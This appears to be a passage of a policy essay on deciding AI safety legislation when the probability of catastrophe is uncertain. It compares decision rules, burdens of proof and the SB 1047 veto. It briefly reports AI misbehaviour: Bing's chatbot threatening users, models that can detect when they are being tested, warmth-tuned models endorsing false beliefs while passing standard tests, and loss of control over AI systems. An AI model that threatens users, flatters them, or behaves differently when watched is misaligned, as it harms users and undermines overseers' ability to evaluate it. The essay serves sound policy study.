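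The method becomes fragile when it combines experts' views. Lohn considers two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent is ignorance, their evidence fails to support a catastrophe only when both are uninformative, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, their views conflict, and Lohn compares two rules for handling the conflict. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up what remains, which gives a Belief of about 0.04. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. The same two statements can therefore produce a Belief as low as 0.03 or as high as 0.32, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst chose. These rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, so they double-count anything both experts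 learned from the same articles.

The probability formula also has an odd consequence. If an expert has very little evidence for catastrophe and none against, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], the formula gives a probability of 100 per cent. Lohn accepts that the method can produce paradoxes, and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". His proposal works better as a way to question witnesses than as a calculation. Asking them "What is your evidence that this won't happen?" is useful even if none of them can honestly answer with a figure such as 0.003.

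### Using the figures in a debate

A legislator can fairly say that many informed people, including some self-described sceptics, consider the risk of an AI catastrophe too high. Several sceptics in the 2023 project were uncomfortable with their own estimates. One of them thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25 per cent chance. The 250-fold gap may not affect the vote of a fellow legislator who agrees.

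She can also choose the forecast that matches the harm her bill addresses. For a law about incidents that kill 50 people, the 62 per cent estimate is far more relevant than any figure for extinction, although it too is only an opinion. She can also ask expert witnesses what test result would change their minds, and by what date, and then fund independent evaluators to run the test.

She shouldn't present any of these probabilities as a measured rate, or read a low one as proof that AI is safe. The probabilities don't show what a bill would achieve. When the Delphi experts assumed "pragmatic" safeguards, their average for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent, but Saeri and colleagues didn't define the safeguards, so each expert may have imagined a different law. The figures also leave out the benefits a restriction might delay. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts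 Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters associated rapid progress with a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

Senator Becker's comparison to an aeroplane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing needs several qualifications. The closest support from the newest panel is the median expert's estimate that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If progress is slow, the estimate is 2 per cent, and a different panel might have given different figures. If a bill is worth passing at 10 per cent but not at 0.1 per cent, whether it passes depends on which experts the legislature happened to ask, unless legislators can decide without relying on a single number.

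## Choosing a decision rule

Legislators may still be able to decide when experts can't agree on a probability. A decision rule is a procedure for choosing between options, given a list of each one's possible outcomes. Some rules require a probability for every outcome, while others require none. Different rules can lead to different votes on the same bill, and an invented bill makes the reasons easier to see.

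### Expected value and the break-even probability

Suppose experts disagree about whether a new technology is dangerous. If the danger is real, the expected loss from it is $10,000 billion. A safety bill would cut that loss to $9,000 billion, but it would cost $20 billion whether or not the danger is real. In billions of dollars, the total losses are:

| | Without the bill | With the bill |
|---|---|---|
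| The danger is real | 10,000 | 9,020 |
| There is no danger | 0 | 20 |

To find an expected value, an analyst multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The bill saves 1,000 if the danger is real, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability of danger is above 2 per cent:

break-even probability = cost ÷ reduction in loss = 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%

One adviser puts the probability at 0.38 per cent and another puts it at 3 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, these were the median estimates of the probability of extinction among superforecasters and AI experts respectively. They serve only as example figures here, because nobody has estimated the probability of this imaginary danger and a loss of $10,000 billion is far short of extinction. The first adviser calculates that the bill's expected benefit is $3.8 billion, so she rejects it. The second calculates $30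 billion, so he accepts it.

If the drafters could achieve the same protection for $2 billion, the break-even probability would fall to 0.2 per cent and both advisers would accept the bill. Their estimates of the danger would still differ by a factor of eight, but legislators would no longer need to decide which was right before voting.

The bill's effectiveness matters as much as its cost. If it reduced the loss by only $500 billion, the $20 billion version would break even at a probability of 4 per cent, and the worried adviser would reject it too.

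An analyst who knows only a range of probabilities can sometimes use the same test. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) calls this bounded uncertainty. He imagines a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits will fall. The $2 billion bill is similar because both advisers' estimates are above its break-even probability. The $20 billion bill is harder because its break-even probability falls between the two estimates.

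### Rules that need no probabilities

Under maximin, a legislator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of 9,020 with the bill and 10,000 without it, so she passes the bill.

Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. That regret is 980 for rejecting the bill, if the danger is real, and 20 for passing it, if there is no danger. A legislator who follows this rule therefore also passes the bill, reaching the worried adviser's conclusion without using his estimate or anyone else's.

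An opponent then points out that the law itself might do harm. It could, for instance, delay a medical discovery and so cause a loss of 1,500. He adds a row to the table:

| | Without the bill | With the bill |
|---|---|---|
| There is no danger and the law backfires | 0 | 1,520 |

The largest regret from passing the bill is now 1,520, while the largest regret from rejecting it is still 980. A legislator using minimax regret now votes against the bill. One using maximin still votes for it, because the worst outcomes remain 9,020 and 10,000.

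The opponent didn't have to show that a backfire was likely, because under minimax regret a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as a one-in-three chance. Any backfire that does more than 960 in harm would defeat the bill. Supporters could respond by adding a state in which the danger is ten times as large. Rejecting the bill would then carry a regret of 9,980, and the vote would change back. The people who list the possible states can therefore decide the result, so legislators should find out who they are and what they left out.

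The choice under minimax regret also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone proposes a moratorium that costs 4,000 and would reduce the loss from a real danger to 4,000. With the backfire still in the table, the largest regrets are 4,000 for the moratorium, 2,000 for doing nothing and 1,520 for the bill. Adding the moratorium, which the legislator wouldn't choose, would therefore lead her to pass the bill she had just rejected.

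Maximin has a similar weakness. The figure of 9,000 is an average, and the bill may have a one-in-ten chance of preventing a disaster that costs 10,000. The disaster could then happen despite the bill, so the worst loss would be 10,020 with the bill and 10,000 without it. Legislators who applied maximin strictly would have to reject the bill to avoid the extra 20. Phillips-Robins raises this problem for pandemics. No policy rules out the worst pandemic, so a policymaker who looks only at the worst outcome cannot choose between policies.

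Another rule treats every listed state as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. With two states, the bill's expected benefit is 500 and its cost is 20, so it passes. With the backfire added as a third state, the expected benefit falls to 333 and there is an expected backfire loss of 500 on top of the cost of 20, so the bill fails. Sunstein considers the principle arbitrary, since people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal.

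| Rule | Danger or no danger | With the backfire added |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, danger at 0.38% | Reject | Reject |
| Expected value, danger at 3% | Pass | Pass if the chance of a backfire is below 0.67% |
| Equal probabilities | Pass | Reject |
| Maximin | Pass | Pass |
| Minimax regret | Pass | Reject |

Expected value gives some protection against far-fetched states, because anyone who adds one must also say how likely it is. The worried adviser expects the bill to bring a net gain of 10, so he changes his vote only if the chance of losing 1,500 is above 10 ÷ 1,500, or about 0.67 per cent.

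The minimum wage produces a different pattern. The 11 studies that CBO used in 2019 imply that a 10 per cent pay rise could change affected workers' total earnings by between −8.7 and +14.4 per cent. A legislator who cares about total earnings and uses maximin rejects the increase, since doing nothing guarantees that earnings will not fall. Under minimax regret she passes it, because the 14.4 per cent gain she could miss by voting no is larger than the 8.7 per cent loss she could cause by voting yes. She also passes it under expected value, because CBO's mean elasticity of −0.29 implies a gain of about 6.8 per cent. Maximin is a poor choice here because it ignores CBO's judgement that the worst figure is very unlikely.

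### Testing a bill against many futures

Analysts who use robust decision making work out how a proposed policy would perform in many possible futures, without first trying to settle how likely each future is. They look for the conditions in which the policy fails, change it to make those failures rarer or less severe, and test it again. They want a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

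In the invented example, an analyst might ask what would make the $2 billion bill a mistake. If the probability of a catastrophe is 3 per cent, the bill is worth its cost as long as it would reduce the loss by at least $67 billion. If the probability is 0.38 per cent, it must reduce the loss by at least $526 billion. The drafters hope for $1,000 billion, so both advisers can support the bill unless it is only about half as effective as planned. The legislature can then ask what might weaken it that much, such as developers moving abroad, and amend the bill. These weaknesses are easier to investigate than the probability of a catastrophe.

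Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply the method to emergencies caused by AI. They object to the usual practice of ranking threats by likelihood and preparing for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government did not prepare for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues instead look for government capabilities that would help in many emergencies. They cover four kinds of threat, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. For each threat they collect eight scenarios, one for every combination of three either-or features, such as whether the harm is intended.

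They then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds, a government could begin this work before its members agree on how much risk to accept.

The pilot is weak evidence for the result. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities. Four of the five rules also use the same minimum standard of effectiveness, which partly explains why the rankings were similar. The fifth rule counts only measures that would stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use ranked first.

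Robust decision making also leaves much power with the people who write the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios American emergency planners once used concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities. Their own method of fixing the features in advance makes the choices easier for outsiders to challenge, though it doesn't remove bias.

### When waiting is worth it

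A legislature can also postpone the decision and try to learn more. The value of information is how much learning something would improve the expected result of a decision. It is zero if nothing the legislature could learn would change its vote.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the worried adviser is right about the danger, and a one-in-four chance that the sceptic is. Her own probability is then about 2.35 per cent, slightly above the break-even point of the $20 billion bill:

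0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 0.38% ≈ 2.35%

If she passes the bill now, she expects a net gain of about $3.5 billion. If a study could show immediately which adviser was right, she would pass the bill only if the worried adviser was. She would then have a three in four chance of gaining $10 billion, or $7.5 billion on average. The study would therefore be worth about $4 billion.

Real studies take time, and the harm may occur before they finish. Waiting is worse than acting whenever the protection lost in the meantime is worth more than the information. The legislator sees a three-in-four chance that the worried adviser is right, in which case the protection is worth $30 billion, so its expected value to her is $22.5 billion. The study is worth $4 billion, so waiting for it is worse if the delay would forfeit more than about 18 per cent of the protection.

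Any delay to the $2 billion bill is a mistake. Both advisers already support it, so a study to find out which of them is right couldn't change the vote.

The example also assumes that the study would settle the matter. Another state could have learned a good deal about a $20 fast-food wage by watching California for two years, though its workers would have gone without the higher pay. In the 2023 project, even the best test that forecasters identified would barely have narrowed their disagreement about the risk of human extinction from AI.

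Since 2003, federal guidance has allowed agencies to consider deferring a decision while they collect data, with the caution that delay has costs. Sunstein points out that agencies will often be unable to calculate those costs because they lack the information they would be waiting for.

### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, governments act against a serious threat even when nobody can establish how likely it is. The principle has many versions, and maximin is one of the more precise ones.

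The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense when people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than they can be sure of, and the alternatives could end in something they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental threats, adding that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and another brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds gives up very little by choosing the $50 option.

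Sunstein accepts much of this reasoning but doubts that many disputed laws meet the condition about gains. If a society could prevent a possible catastrophe for almost nothing, it should, and we don't need a theory to see that. Removing every worst case from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also imagines a society that spends heavily to eliminate each of many possible catastrophes of unknown probability. It might have no money left to deal with a very bad hazard that had a 90 per cent chance of happening.

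Older examples also give reason to be cautious about maximin. The philosopher Jon Elster recommended it for nuclear power in 1983, and Gardiner applied his own principle to genetically modified crops in 2006. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

Sunstein therefore proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the country would lose by avoiding it. Legislators can often answer both questions roughly even when they have no probabilities. If allowing a new technology could either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million, maximin requires a ban. Sunstein would consider rejecting the ban, because a country can easily absorb a loss of $10 million.

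Sunstein (2020, *Maximin*) called the maximin rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive in some conditions. By 2024 he considered strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as a possible case.

Tokson is more confident, and considers AI a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin, because its future is uncertain and the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial. He thinks passing a law that would meaningfully reduce that risk is better than waiting until someone can quantify the costs and benefits. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers, as a small step in the right direction. The governor vetoed it later that year. But Tokson also allows that a law could be unjustified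 if the innovation likely to be lost outweighed the harm prevented, which puts him closer to Sunstein than his praise of maximin suggests.

The argument for maximin is much stronger for some AI laws than for others. A duty to publish safety plans would give up few of AI's benefits, so a legislator could support it on Sunstein's terms without estimating the probability of catastrophe. Stopping frontier development altogether could delay medical and economic gains of unknown but possibly enormous size. Those who want to stop it need to argue that catastrophe is fairly likely, because the worst case alone doesn't justify risking those gains.

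Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks. He imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, with a 0.001 per cent chance that its trials missed a serious long-term problem. Under maximin, a regulator would have to refuse it. Sunstein can reply that his version of the principle applies only when the probability is unknown, and in this example the regulator knows it.

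Phillips-Robins argues that Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic doesn't avoid the difficulty. A 0.01 per cent risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001 per cent risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not. Regulators need probabilities to set the right threshold for each threat, which they could then use in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

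### Whether people can always assign a probability

Phillips-Robins goes further and argues that deep uncertainty makes no sense as a concept for practical policymaking. He relies on Milton Friedman's argument that economists can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every event. For example, a commuter may insist that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but if she still takes the train to work, she is acting as if that chance is very small.

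The "Dutch book" argument is meant to show that a rational person's betting prices must follow the laws of probability. Suppose a woman would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a technology proves dangerous, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. She can avoid such losses only if the prices she considers fair for the two tickets add up to $1, just as the probabilities of danger and no danger add up to 100 per cent.

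She could also refuse to bet at a single price. If she would buy the danger ticket for no more than 1 cent and sell it for no less than 10, the bookmaker can't use it to guarantee himself a profit. Her prices then express a range, and nothing in the argument requires her to narrow it to one number. Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers can't refuse to bet, because doing nothing is also a bet.

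Sunstein agrees that choices reveal something about what people believe, but denies that this removes the uncertainty. His two Labradors also make decisions about cars and strangers, and an observer could infer probabilities from their behaviour, but that would not mean the dogs know the odds. Elster, whom both writers quote, similarly argues that a political scientist could, if asked, give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would want to base a policy on it.

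Phillips-Robins replies that precautionary rules depend on human intuition too, and that people's intuitions are no less biased than their estimates. Since policymakers can't avoid making implicit estimates, he wants them to make better estimates and improve them as they learn.

Both sides are partly right, and the break-even calculation shows how much they need to settle. A legislator who votes for the $20 billion bill because of its expected value acts as if the probability of danger is at least 2 per cent. She has to judge only whether the probability is above or below 2 per cent, not whether it is 3 per cent or 60 per cent. That can still be a hard judgement, but it is much easier to defend than a precise forecast.

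### Fat tails

Expected value becomes unreliable when extreme losses make up much of the total. Heights have thin tails, so extreme values are very rare. Hardly anyone is over eight feet tall, and nobody has reached nine. Extreme values are more common in share prices, which have fat tails. Phillips-Robins calculates that if monthly changes in the American S&P 500 index followed a bell curve, as heights do, the largest rise in 150 years would have been about 16 per cent. The largest was actually 50.3 per cent.

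A simple example shows why this matters. For losses with a thin tail, suppose each tenfold increase in size makes a loss a hundred times less likely. For losses with a fat tail, suppose it makes a loss only ten times less likely:

| Size of loss | Chance, thin tail | Added to expected loss | Chance, fat tail | Added to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1% | 1 |
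| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 1 |

The expected loss with the thin tail never rises above about 1.11, however many rows an analyst adds. With the fat tail, each new row adds 1, so the total has no limit.

The economist Martin Weitzman saw this problem in climate change. As Phillips-Robins explains his argument, climate scientists gave a 90 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by two to five degrees. That left about a 5 per cent chance of more than five degrees. Scientists don't know whether the possible values follow a bell curve, which would leave little chance of warming above about six degrees, or have a fat tail, which would leave more than a 1 per cent chance of warming above ten.

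Weitzman's "dismal theorem" adds the assumption that each lost dollar hurts more as people become poorer. If the tail is fat enough, the expected harm can then be infinite, and society should give up almost all of its income to avoid the risk.

Phillips-Robins objects that the harm can't be infinite, because extinction sets a limit and people accept some risk of death in return for other things. But analysts then have to choose a value for the limit, and the result depends on it. In the fat-tailed example, the expected loss is 3 if losses stop at 1,000 and 6 if they stop at a million. Nobody has the data to determine how fat the tail is for AI, so analysts who put a figure on the worst case should show how the result changes with a larger or smaller one.

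### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

If the possible loss is large enough, expected value seems to justify almost anything. The judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion. At that value, a $20 billion law that was certain to prevent extinction would be worth passing if the chance of extinction without it were 1 in 30,000. Someone who valued humanity's future a thousand times more highly would pass it at 1 in 30 million.

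Posner also discussed some scientists' suggestion that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of collapsing the Earth into an extremely dense sphere. If extinction is bad enough, regulators should perhaps have banned accelerators, however slim the chance. By that reasoning, anyone could block a project merely by suggesting that it might end the world. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, or Pascal's Mugging.

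This reasoning is hard to reject outright. Phillips-Robins points out that a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than the certainty of saving one. A slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still. But if people keep accepting trades that each cut the chance of success by a thousandth of one per cent, the chance of saving anyone falls below one in a million after about 1.4 million trades. A critic has to explain which trade was the first bad one.

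Phillips-Robins's practical answer is to give extraordinary claims less belief. An analyst who finds that a programme would save billions of lives is more likely to have made a mistake than one who finds that it would save ten. In some statistical models, the expected value of a measure falls as the claimed benefit grows, because the claim loses credibility faster than the benefit increases.

He therefore recommends starting with a cost-benefit analysis and adding a detailed argument in words. The argument matters most when the result depends on a very small probability of a very large loss. For an AI bill, that would mean explaining how a catastrophe could happen, why the evidence makes it credible and how the bill would make it less likely.

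The fanaticism objection is weaker against AI laws than it appears, because the usual estimates aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, is about 1 in 20,000 a year. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes risks below 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. A critic can reasonably doubt the evidence for the 0.38 per cent, but can't dismiss a risk that large just for being remote.

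### The federal guidance in force

American federal agencies analyse the costs and benefits of their regulations using the 2003 version of Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB issued a replacement in November 2023, but President Trump ordered the office to revoke it (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

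The change affects any measure against a distant danger, because the two versions discount future benefits at different rates. The standard rates are 3 and 7 per cent a year in the 2003 circular, and 2 per cent in the 2023 version for effects over the next few decades. Suppose the $20 billion bill's saving of $1,000 billion came 50 years from now:

| Annual discount rate | Present value of the saving ($ billion) | Break-even probability |
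|---|---|---|
| 2% | 372 | 5.4% |
| 3% | 228 | 8.8% |
| 7% | 34 | 59% |

An agency using a 7 per cent discount rate could therefore reject the bill even if it considered the danger as likely as not. The discount rate can matter more than the disagreement between the advisers.

The 2003 circular also gives agencies limited help when they have no reliable probabilities. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls such cases a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis and notes that decision theorists have not agreed on a solution. Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment on catastrophic risks in 2022, but the 2003 text is back in force, so agencies still have no such guidance.

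Other policies have made the analysis less important. Trump's order requires agencies to identify at least ten regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new regulation's costs. These requirements count a regulation's costs but not the harm it prevents, so the invented bill would count as a $20 billion cost whether the danger had a probability of 0.38 per cent or 38 per cent. The order makes exceptions for some regulations, including those on national security, and for costs that a statute requires.

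In October 2025, the White House office that reviews regulations cut its review time for deregulatory measures from 90 days to 28. It also listed some benefits of deregulation that agencies don't have to quantify (*Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, The Regulatory Review, 2025). In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) call the administration's approach a major departure from the respect for economic analysis that began under President Reagan.

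None of this binds Congress or a state legislature when it votes on a bill, but it matters if Congress passes a broad law and leaves a federal agency to write the details. Congress can reduce the uncertainty by requiring a particular safeguard in the statute instead of allowing the agency to adopt one. It can also commission its own analysis. The Regulatory Review concludes that cost-benefit analysis of regulations can survive only if it is done outside the executive branch.

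## Deciding how much evidence to demand

Legislators who have chosen a decision rule must still settle how strong the evidence has to be before a law restricts anyone (the standard of proof) and who must produce it (the burden of proof). The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody knows the answer. A drug company in the United States must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so a medicine without that evidence stays off the market. No federal statute requires similar proof for a new AI model, so developers can generally release one without it.

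Some developers have taken on the burden of showing that their models are safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would do so. If the companies had required proof of danger before adding safeguards, the same test results would have justified releasing the models without them.

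The burden of proof matters for the minimum wage too. Dube and Lindner's interval for restaurant jobs runs from a moderate loss to a moderate gain. On that evidence, opponents of an increase would fail if they had to prove that it destroys jobs, and so would supporters if they had to prove that it doesn't.

### Two ways to be wrong

A legislature can act on a danger that isn't there, or fail to act on one that is. If it demands more evidence, it will raise fewer false alarms and miss more real dangers. The right standard therefore depends on what each error costs:

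required probability = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent. An ordinary civil court treats the two errors as equally bad, so its threshold is 50 per cent. The invented $20 billion safety bill has a break-even probability of 2 per cent by the same reasoning, because a false alarm would cost $20 billion and a miss $980 billion.

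The amount of evidence needed to justify AI regulation therefore depends on the measure. A ban that would forfeit large benefits needs much more evidence than a duty to file a report. The formula also leaves out the option of collecting more evidence first, and most of the argument over AI has been about that option.

### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to write protocols to prevent catastrophes, send their safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety.

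Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he objected that the bill was not informed by an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

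His most specific complaint was that the bill applied to models that were expensive to build, when smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also thought it unreasonable to apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He was asking for evidence that a model's size is a good guide to its danger. Better evidence about the probability of catastrophe would not have answered either objection.

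In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the veto message seemed to contradict itself. Newsom had written that "safety protocols must be adopted", and the bill's main effect would have been to make anyone who spent $100 million on a model create, publish and follow such protocols. This is a fair criticism of Newsom's argument about evidence, but it doesn't answer his objection about small models.

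Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had made the argument more bluntly in an open letter to Newsom, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). That was true, but it would also be true just before a first catastrophe.

### Strong evidence for costly laws

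Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers had published a more careful version of the case for evidence, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They didn't define the phrase, but it presumably means laws that are costly or hard to reverse. They warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk might do more harm than good.

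They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to that already posed by older tools such as search engines. Suppose a would-be poisoner has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding with a search engine and a 1.5 per cent chance with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is half a percentage point, and a law that removed it would leave two-thirds of the danger.

They also proposed a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a dangerous capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a condition will arise could still agree on what to do if it does. A 2024 article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, gave an example. If a model could give a terrorist useful advice, its developer could release it only after showing that a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice.

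The weakness of this approach is that a response tied to a test result will never begin if nobody has to run the test. Bommasani and colleagues called for more transparency but thought the details, including which models to cover and what developers should report, needed further study.

### Laws that look for evidence

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is skewed, so a legislature that waits for more of it will systematically neglect some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that led to it, so outside researchers learned little.

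Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler bias in the words it associates with that group is harder to detect and tends to survive the training. Harms that have never happened have no record to measure. The space shuttle *Challenger* had made nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986. Even with a 28 per cent chance of failure on every flight, it would have had about a 5 per cent chance of completing nine in a row.

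Money could also skew the evidence. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a large majority of the academic computer scientists sampled had at some time worked for or received funding from big technology companies. They add that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that it didn't list. A legislator would want to know about those ties, though they don't refute the article.

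Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers work, as a rule requiring nutrition labels does for food companies. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents produce the missing evidence.

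Without such a duty, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company in court. If every developer must document its risks, one with nothing on file looks careless instead of prudent.

Casper and colleagues too readily treat the cost of process rules as negligible. Their example is a company that does some unnecessary paperwork because it falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Commissioning an outside assessment costs more than that, and a developer can meet a reporting duty with documents that reveal very little. They also answer the worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules by saying that lawmakers would adopt those rules because the evidence had persuaded them. That is a good answer if the disclosures are representative, but a system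 that collects only incidents will make a technology look worse than one that also records how often nothing went wrong.

The two positions have since moved closer together. In 2025 the original seventeen researchers and three new co-authors restated their case, listing several industry ties. This time they urged policymakers to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and to protect outsiders who test models in good faith. They also acknowledged that tobacco companies had exploited inconclusive studies to prevent regulation.

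### What California's experts counted as evidence

After the veto, Newsom asked outside researchers for a "science-based trajectory analysis" (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). One of them was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had also signed the 2024 article. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, was published in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) counted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence, as well as observed harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

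The nuclear example is stronger than the case for AI, because physicists can make the prediction from a tested theory. For AI, the report relied mainly on signs of growing capability since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. Developers reported that their models were close to giving novices real help with biological weapons, and new research suggested that models could often detect when someone was testing them.

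Bommasani and colleagues also used the early internet to show how waiting for evidence can do harm. Researchers had warned about weak security for years before a graduate student released a self-copying program in 1988. It compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. The incident provided evidence of the risk, but designers had already built the weaknesses into the network, and many persisted.

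Legislating early can also entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." It arises because AI systems improve within months, but evidence about their effects takes longer to collect.

The evidence is weaker for some dangers than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and from cyberattacks. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Tests before release can also miss problems. In one study, models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs, yet they scored about as well as other models on standard tests.

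A law that requires developers to produce evidence eases the dilemma, because it commits the legislature to little and shortens the wait for evidence. Many researchers now share this view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that policymakers set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. Newsom signed SB 53, a law built largely on transparency, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Bengio and colleagues caution that such measures are too new for anyone to know how useful they are. Legislators considering a ban or a pause still face the full dilemma, since they may not get conclusive evidence of a catastrophic risk until the catastrophe happens.

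### Manufactured doubt and honest doubt

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the campaigns that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies ran against regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations, each urging caution until the science is clearer, and ask readers to guess the speakers. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. They sound alike, but this shows only that sincere and insincere people use the same words.

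The California report has better evidence about the older industries, because it compares what companies knew with what they told the public. Tobacco companies' research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". Exxon's scientists forecast global warming well, but the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

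Like the tobacco companies, frontier AI developers know more about their products than anyone else does, and many of them would lose money if strict rules delayed a release. But by 1964 the evidence against cigarettes included studies comparing the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, and no similar evidence exists for AI catastrophe. Nobody has produced a secret company study that settles the size of the risk. Many developers publish worrying test results, and Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they don't assume AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives.

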